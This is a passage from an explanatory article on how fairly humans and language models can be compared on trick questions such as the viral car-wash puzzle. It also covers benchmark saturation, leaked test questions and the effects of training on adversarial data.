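Many people objected that humans would fail too, so Opper had Rapidata give 10,000 people the same two options. 71.5% chose "drive", far fewer than Wunderlich had expected. He writes that people did better than 48 of the 53 models, but seven models scored 80% or more in his own results, so the correct number is 46.

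People still did far better than the typical model. In total, the models chose "drive" in 106 of 530 runs, or 20%. But more than a quarter of these people chose "walk", so the human score is too low to support the idea that anyone would get this right. A single "walk" from a model is therefore a mistake that many of these people also made, and answering "walk" in all ten runs is stronger evidence of a consistent error.

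Wunderlich describes GPT-5, which answered correctly in seven of ten runs, as about as reliable as the average human. Ten runs are too few to establish this, because they are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The GPT-5 figure also measures how often one model answered the same question correctly, while the human figure measures how many people did so when each was asked once. The human figure could mean that 71.5% of people would always say "drive", or that most people would sometimes slip.

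The human score here also depends on how answers are combined. If we drew random groups of five from these 10,000 people, about 86% of the groups would vote for "drive". A vote of all 10,000 would give the right answer and a human score of 100%. The sampling error on the 71.5% is less than one point, but this is still a single question, and that precision applies only to this wording and this crowd. We can infer little from it about how people handle similar problems.

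### Inattention and ambiguity

Rapidata finds its respondents in apps such as Duolingo and Candy Crush, where users can spend a few seconds on a task instead of watching an advert (VentureBeat, *Rapidata emerges to shorten AI model development cycles from months to days*). Some respondents probably tap a button without reading.

Teikari's picture questions can be used to estimate how many people tap at random. Individual answers to them were wrong 8.4% of the time. If all these errors came from random tapping, about 17% of answers were random, because half of random taps are right. The same rate on the car wash question would account for 8.4 of the 28.5 percentage points of "walk" answers. 57% of people would have had to tap at random to produce all of them. The two tests were months apart and used different kinds of question, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that many people read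 the question and still chose "walk".

Some of them may have understood the question differently. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* quotes a defender of the models who called it a stupid and unclear example. When Opper's *I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50m away* later gave six models a reworded version, GPT-5.4 chose to take the car but mentioned that walking would make sense in some cases, such as when someone else brings the car.

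Ambiguity is a poor explanation for the models' answers in Wunderlich's test. Those that chose walking cited the short distance, fuel and the environment, and did not mention a second driver. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it. People could only press one of two buttons and could not give a reason, so we can't tell whether those who chose walking were hasty, read the question differently or failed to think of the car. A right answer can also come from bad reasoning. Perplexity's Sonar model once chose "drive" because walking burns calories, and producing food to replace them pollutes.

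### The same question with the catch removed

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied the problem with more careful human ratings and a better design in *The Model Says Walk*. A model might answer "drive" because it infers that the car must be there, or because it treats driving as the safe answer to any such question. To tell these apart, they also asked questions without the hidden requirement. For example, someone going to the car wash only to buy a gift card should walk.

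They wrote 100 pairs of everyday scenarios that differ by one small edit, such as "lamp" for "couch" when the problem is whether something is too heavy to carry. One option in each pair respects the hidden requirement, as driving does. If $p_A$ is the probability of choosing that option when the requirement applies, and $p_R$ the probability of choosing it when the requirement is gone, then

$$\text{selectivity} = p_A - p_R$$

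A model that always plays safe scores 100% on ordinary accuracy and 0 on selectivity. The researchers tested ten models as they stood in July 2026, including these four:

| | Requirement applies ($p_A$) | Requirement removed ($p_R$) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
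| Human raters | 96.5% | 9.8% | 0.87 |

The human raters were 22 trained volunteers who received $35 an hour. Five of them judged each version of a scenario, and no rater saw two versions of the same scenario. Unlike Rapidata's respondents, they could also answer "both", "depends" or "neither".

The raters scored far above the 71.5% from the phone apps, but we can't attribute the whole difference to pay and training, because the questions were different and the raters helped choose them. Li and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least four of its five raters agreed on each version, which alone guarantees a human selectivity of at least 0.6. The researchers acknowledge that their human figure is optimistic, and a new group of people would probably score somewhat lower. So although nine of the ten models were less selective than these raters, some of those nine may already match an ordinary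 person.

The ten models still did worst on questions similar to the original one. When the hidden requirement was that something had to be at the destination, their answers met it 73% of the time on average, compared with 92% to 100% for other kinds of requirement. Their answer was "drive" only 46% of the time when the question was whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car.

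By then the viral question had become a poor test. All six models in Opper's later poll chose the car, although the new wording ("take my car") also gave a stronger hint. IBM researcher Marina Danilevsky said models had already learned the example because it was on Reddit. The tyre results suggest that a model can learn one famous question and still fail related ones.

Human and model scores can be compared only when they come from the same items. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on a larger set of 1,145 similar traps, such as fuelling an electric car at a petrol station, and the best model avoided only 54.8% of them. The researchers had rewritten and selected the items until a strong model failed on them, so this score is a poor guide to ordinary use. It also can't be compared with the 96.5% from Li and colleagues' raters to calculate a gap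 between people and models, because those raters judged different questions.

### Giving people and models the same chance

Psychologists have long had to distinguish what infants and animals know (competence) from what they manage to do on a particular test (performance). A baby who drops a toy may know that things fall but lack the motor control to hold on. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers should make the same distinction for machines. To make comparisons fairer, he suggests giving machines human limitations, giving people machine limitations, or adapting the task to each.

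Test conditions can change how people compare with language models. Lakretz and colleagues (2022) found that people did better than models at matching a verb to a distant subject in nested sentences, such as the invented "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are old". Lampinen (2023) pointed out that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) reports that when Lampinen added a few examples to the models' prompt to make up for this, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than people had attempted.

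The people had practised, so a fair comparison doesn't require testing the models unaided, even if the examples taught them the task. Lampinen's result shows that the original gap was no evidence of a missing ability, but not that models process grammar as people do.

Instructions had an even larger effect on the car wash question. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose "drive" in 100 of 100 runs when told only to follow a structured reasoning method called STAR. When the same method was placed inside two longer prompts of the kind used in a commercial product, the model succeeded in 0 of 20 runs with one and 6 of 20 with the other. The model's scores, like the 71.5% for humans, reflect the conditions under which they were measured.

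A prompt can also give too much help. Telling the model to list everything that must be true before the plan can work gives away much of what the question is meant to test, and may not even improve the answers. When Li and colleagues tried such a prompt on GPT-5.4, accuracy didn't change where a requirement applied, and the model became about five points more likely to respect requirements that weren't there. A reasonable rule is to give people and models the same instructions and practice, and to also report the scores of both without the help.

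Some differences between testing people and testing models will remain. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* notes that people get tired over many trials, while algorithms don't, and that people can't set aside what they already know. It can also be tempting to judge people and models by different standards. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses anthropofabulation, the philosopher Cameron Buckner's term for the bias of measuring other minds against an inflated idea of human ability. Someone shows this bias if they dismiss a person's answer of "walk" as a lapse of attention but take the same answer from a model as proof that it can't reason, unless they have further evidence, such as the models that failed ten times out of ten.

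### When people fall for the same changes

People sometimes lose accuracy on the same altered problems as models. Jia and Liang's distracting sentences lowered people's accuracy, though far less than the models', and people were also less accurate with symbols in Lewis and Mitchell's harder letter puzzles.

The clearest case of people sharing a machine's error involves pictures. Firestone describes an experiment in which Elsayed and colleagues altered photographs to fool image-recognition networks. Such alterations are usually too faint for people to see, but these had to work even on networks whose input passed through a simulated human retina. One altered photograph of a cat then looked like a dog to people too, at least when they saw it only briefly. In another study, Zhou and Firestone showed people patterns of noise that networks had confidently labelled as familiar objects. When people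 had to choose from the networks' labels, they picked the same label as the networks more often than chance would predict.

Differences between people and machines can remain even under fairer conditions. Firestone's example is a test of whether two shapes are the same, which people find trivial. Nine image networks scored at or near chance on it, and neither human eyesight nor the choice of labels could explain the gap. Those networks are now old, and they were not language models.

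An altered problem can be easier for people but harder for models. *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Mathematics?* (2024) changed problems in which the number of people matters into similar-looking ones in which it doesn't. In an invented pair, the first problem asks how long eight painters need to paint a fence that takes four painters six hours, and the second asks how long eight listeners need to hear a song that takes four listeners six minutes. Claude 3's accuracy fell from 62% to 22%, and GLM-4's from 65.3% to 28%. People found the new problems easier, so Claude 3's excess drop relative to people was more than 40 points. In about 53% of their wrong answers, the models applied the old method and still included the number of people in the calculation. Both models are more than two years old, but the comparison is worth repeating with newer ones.

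## What happens to scores after a benchmark is released

A low score on a new test describes the models that existed when the test came out. Scores on GLUE, HellaSwag and all three ARC-AGI tests later rose a lot. How to interpret the original failure depends on why the scores rose. A model that has acquired the missing skill should also handle the next altered test, but one that has only been trained for this test may fail again.

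### Sixty benchmarks at one moment

A benchmark is saturated when it no longer separates the best models. To find out how common this is, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, took the five best published scores on each of 60 text benchmarks. They compared the gap between first and fifth place with the gap that chance could produce. If $s_1$ and $s_5$ are those two scores and $n$ is the number of questions, their saturation index is

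$$S = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{s_1-s_5}{\text{SE}}\right)^2\right) \qquad \text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1)+s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}$$

The saturation index is exp(−(gap/SE)²), where the gap is the difference between the highest and lowest scores among the top five models, and SE is the estimated sampling error in that gap. The index is 1 when the five models tie and approaches 0 as their scores spread out. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the top five scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. The gap is 1 point and the sampling error is 3.4 points, so the index is exp(−(1/3.4)²), or 0.92. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the researchers class as high or very high saturation.

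That count depends on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error. They divided by the square root of $n$ instead of the usual $n$, to stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results. With $n$, the sampling error on MATH-500 would be 0.7 points and the index only 0.14, even though a 1-point gap still wouldn't be statistically significant. When the researchers tried this version, the benchmarks stayed in nearly the same order, but only 18% stayed in the same one of five saturation levels. The index is therefore better for ranking benchmarks than for counting how many are saturated.

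A benchmark can be saturated even when models haven't mastered the task. LiveBench, a benchmark with regularly updated questions, had a saturation index of 0.99 while the best models scored about 79%. Faulty marking can hold scores down. The article *BYOB* reports that OpenAI examined the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, that its best model couldn't consistently solve, and found that the tests for 59.4% of them rejected correct solutions.

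High saturation was somewhat more common among older benchmarks, affecting 54.5% of those more than five years old compared with 42.9% of those released in the past two years. This trend was not statistically significant by itself, but age was one of the two most consistent predictors of saturation when the researchers analysed all the properties together.

Age also distorts other comparisons. English-only benchmarks were saturated more often than multilingual ones, but they were also older, at 49 months on average compared with 33. Benchmarks with documented faults were more saturated too, and they were also older. Expert-written benchmarks seemed to last longer than crowdsourced ones, even at similar ages, but models have since done well on two of the researchers' examples. One model scored 97.5% on the first version of ARC-AGI, and *BYOB* reports that models now get near-perfect scores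 on many BIG-Bench Hard tasks.

The other consistent predictor was size. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because of how the index is calculated. If MATH-500 had 8,000 questions and the same five scores, its index would fall from 0.92 to 0.71. A larger test can detect smaller differences between models, but its questions don't necessarily stay hard for longer.

Akhtar and colleagues found no significant difference in saturation between the 14 benchmarks that used templates and the 46 that didn't. They also suggest that adversarial or continually renewed benchmarks resist saturation, but didn't compare these as a group with the others. Dynabench, their main example, was not among the 60. The study therefore gives little evidence on whether writing questions to fool a model makes a benchmark last longer.

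### Four tests that people find easy

Recovery is clearer in individual benchmarks. The table covers four on which models started, or seemed to start, well behind people. A dash marks a missing figure and doesn't mean that models still fail the test.

| Benchmark | Released | People | Best model at release | Models level with people | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 2019 | 95.6% | 47.3% | Within a few years | – |
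| WinoGrande | 2019 | 94.0% | 79.1% | – | 91.2% (by 2022) |
| Adversarial NLI, round 3 | 2019 | No separate score | 44.4% | Impossible to date | – |
| SimpleBench | 2024 | 83.7% | 41.7% | September 2026 (unconfirmed) | 86.6% (unconfirmed) |

Without a separate human score, Adversarial NLI has no fixed level for models to reach.

Of the four, SimpleBench has the best-documented recovery in scores. It has 213 six-option multiple-choice questions about space, time and social situations, many of them trick questions, and each model answers every question five times (Epoch AI, *SimpleBench*). In 2024, o1-preview scored 41.7%. By November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had reached 76.4% on the leaderboard. In June 2026, the newsletter writer Doroshenko recorded Claude Fable 5 as the new leader, with 81.9%.

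Models may have passed the human score on SimpleBench in the first week of September. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026) reproduces the leaderboard from 8 September, which gives 86.6% for Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September (Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1*). Tabbit, a web browser company, could not recheck the figure. The introduction on SimpleBench's own page lists Claude Fable as the top model with 81.9%, which would leave people slightly ahead.

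This record supports little more than the claim that models are level with people. The human score comes from nine people who answered 25 questions each. Even if all 225 answers were independent, the margin of error would be about 5 points either way, so a lead of 2.9 points could be chance. An early version of the SimpleBench site, *Simple Bench*, stated that English speakers could score above 90%.

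The scores of weaker models hint at why models failed originally. GPT-4o mini got 10.7%, below the 16.7% expected from guessing among six options. The trick answers seem to have misled it, much as word overlap misled BERT on HANS.

### What could explain a recovery

Suppose one model scores 40% on a test that people find easy, and its successor scores 85% two years later. The successor may have more general ability. Its developer may have trained it on questions in the same format, or the test's own questions may have leaked into its training data. Or the testers may have given it a better harness or more time to reason. Three further tests would help to tell these apart:

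| Cause of the rise | New model, private questions in the same format | New model, same skill in a different format | Old model with the new harness and reasoning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| More general ability | High | High | Low |
| Training on the format | High | Low | Low |
| Leaked questions | Low | Low | Low |
| Better harness or more reasoning | High | High | High |

Testers can distinguish general ability from practice on the format only with an altered version that the developer didn't anticipate. A low result in the last column is less reliable, because an older model may not know how to use extra reasoning time. A real recovery probably has several causes, which would put its scores between these extremes.

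### Checks for leaked questions

OpenAI looked for leaks in February 2026, when it stopped recommending SWE-bench Verified. Its researchers gave GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash a task's ID and a brief hint. *BYOB* reports that each model could reproduce the original code fix, including variable names and comments that appeared nowhere in the problem description. This is strong evidence that all three had been trained on the solutions. The article concludes that the benchmark now tests recall and not coding ability, but this goes further than the evidence, because a model that remembers a solution may still be able to work it out. We would need scores on new tasks of the same kind to know how many points came from memory.

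Another check is to reword the questions. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that models' sensitivity to rewording correlated with contamination. It attributes benchmark scores to a mix of memorized questions, real generalization from training data, and reliance on surface patterns.

Leaks are a less likely explanation for the rise on SimpleBench, whose makers kept the test questions private. The protection isn't perfect, because testing a commercial model sends the questions to its developer's servers. Leaks are also an unlikely cause of the progress Google reports on Humanity's First Exam before its release, because the questions weren't yet public. However, developers could have trained on the viral examples behind it.

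### The same model with more help

The simplest way to measure the effect of reasoning time or a harness is to change it and keep the model the same. SimpleBench's November 2025 leaderboard includes two such comparisons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 44.9% without extended reasoning and 46.4% with it, and o1 scored 36.7% at medium effort and 40.1% at high effort. These gains of 1.5 and 3.4 points are much smaller than the 40-point rise from o1-preview to Claude Fable 5. Newer models may benefit more from reasoning because their developers have trained them to use it well, but in that case the training accounts for part of the gain.

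The models were also tested without an elaborate harness that could explain the rise. The standard prompt was an instruction to choose the most realistic answer and, for most models, to think step by step. The site's makers tried a prompt designed for the benchmark, but it improved scores only slightly.

On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra with its reasoning effort set to "none" scored 35.2% in the standard harness and 96.7% in one that preserves its working between moves, according to ARC Prize. Since the model and the setting were the same, the harness must account for nearly all of the difference. One explanation therefore won't cover every benchmark, because the harness has little effect on a multiple-choice question but matters much more in a long game, where the model has to remember what happened earlier.

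### Training on questions that fooled a model

Training on the format is harder to check, because developers rarely publish their training data. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) studied the effects of such training by randomly assigning crowdworkers to three groups. One group tried to write questions that would fool BERT, another tried to fool a similar model called ELECTRA, and the third wrote questions without seeing any model's answers. All three groups used the same Wikipedia passages and earned 75 cents per five questions. The first two groups earned another 15 cents for each question that fooled the model.

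Random assignment matters here because in most comparisons, adversarial and ordinary datasets also differ in their passages, workers and instructions. The researchers also matched the number of questions taken from each passage. They then trained several models on different mixtures of questions and tested them on three existing adversarial tests and 12 other question-answering datasets. The table gives RoBERTa's average exact-match scores, where an answer counts only if it matches the reference answer exactly.

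| Training questions | Three adversarial tests | Twelve other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| 23,100 original questions | 26.7% | 46.6% |
| The same, plus 11,300 ordinary new ones | 28.7% | 47.7% |
| The same, plus 11,300 that fooled BERT | 36.9% | 42.2% |

Adding the questions that fooled BERT to the training data raised the model's score on adversarial tests by 10 points but lowered it by more than 4 points on other tests. Someone who looked only at the adversarial tests would have concluded that the model had become more robust. On 11 of the 12 other datasets, it did worse than the model trained on ordinary new questions. The exception was DROP, a test of numerical reasoning whose makers had also collected questions that models got wrong.

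Most of the harm came from keeping only the questions that fooled BERT. In another part of the experiment, RoBERTa trained on new questions alone. It averaged 43.9% on the 12 datasets with ordinary questions, 42.6% with a random sample from the workers who were trying to fool BERT, and 38.0% with only their successful questions. The two adversarial sets produced almost the same score on the adversarial tests (33.5% and 32.8%), so selecting the successful questions did not help even there.

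One possible reason is that the questions BERT got wrong included fewer about dates. Each evaluation set had 1,130 questions, of which 148 began with "when" in the ordinary set, but only 50 in the set of questions BERT got wrong. BERT was probably good at finding dates, and workers earned nothing extra for questions it could answer. A model trained on the questions BERT got wrong therefore had less practice at finding dates, which other datasets require.

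The result varied across models. ELECTRA also improved on adversarial tests after training on questions written to fool BERT, but this training lost its advantage over training on ordinary questions when the researchers added the original data. All three models were small by current standards and learned question answering from fewer than 38,000 examples. A frontier model trains on far more varied material, so practice in one format need not make it worse at others. But we can't infer broader improvement from higher scores on adversarial tests without testing for it. Claude Opus 5's results support this caution, since it improved much more on ARC-AGI-3 than on a private set of similar puzzle games.

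### Does a gap on these tests predict failure in use?

People choosing a model for real work want to know whether poor performance on altered questions predicts failure at that work. Two recent studies are relevant, but neither measures this directly.

*On the Measure of a Model* (2025) reports only a limited correlation between scores on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of grid puzzles, and results from LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. ARC-AGI scores were also poor guides to performance on more practical tasks, such as picking out names and other details from text. This is a reason not to choose a writing assistant by its ARC-AGI score. But LMArena votes measure which answers people like, and those answers may be wrong.

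The other study, *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026), cites several 2025 papers which found that the best models on a benchmark often underperform in deployment, even on the same task. It also tests whether weighting some benchmark questions more than others can make the ranking of models match a preferred ranking. This worked surprisingly well across 4,576 models and six benchmarks. However, the preferences came from reward models, programs trained to score answers as people would. The experiments therefore show that benchmarks can predict these programs' judgments, but we still don't know how well they predict users' results.

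This evidence is thin. Both studies concern how models rank against each other, and neither compares a model's drop on altered questions with its failures in use. In Kaushik's experiment, the model that did best on adversarial tests did worst on most other datasets, but those datasets were also tests rather than work people needed done.

A direct study would need a lot of data. Suppose two customer-service models both handle 95% of ordinary requests correctly, but on oddly worded requests one gets 90% right and the other 65%. An altered test would show a large gap between them. But if only 2% of customers word their requests oddly, the weaker model's overall failure rate will be half a percentage point higher. With 10,000 requests for each model, the weaker one would fail about 50 more customers, but the margin of error on the difference is about 0.6 points, so the study could easily miss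 it. Researchers could detect the difference with far fewer requests if they deliberately sampled oddly worded ones, then used how often these occur in practice to estimate the overall effect.
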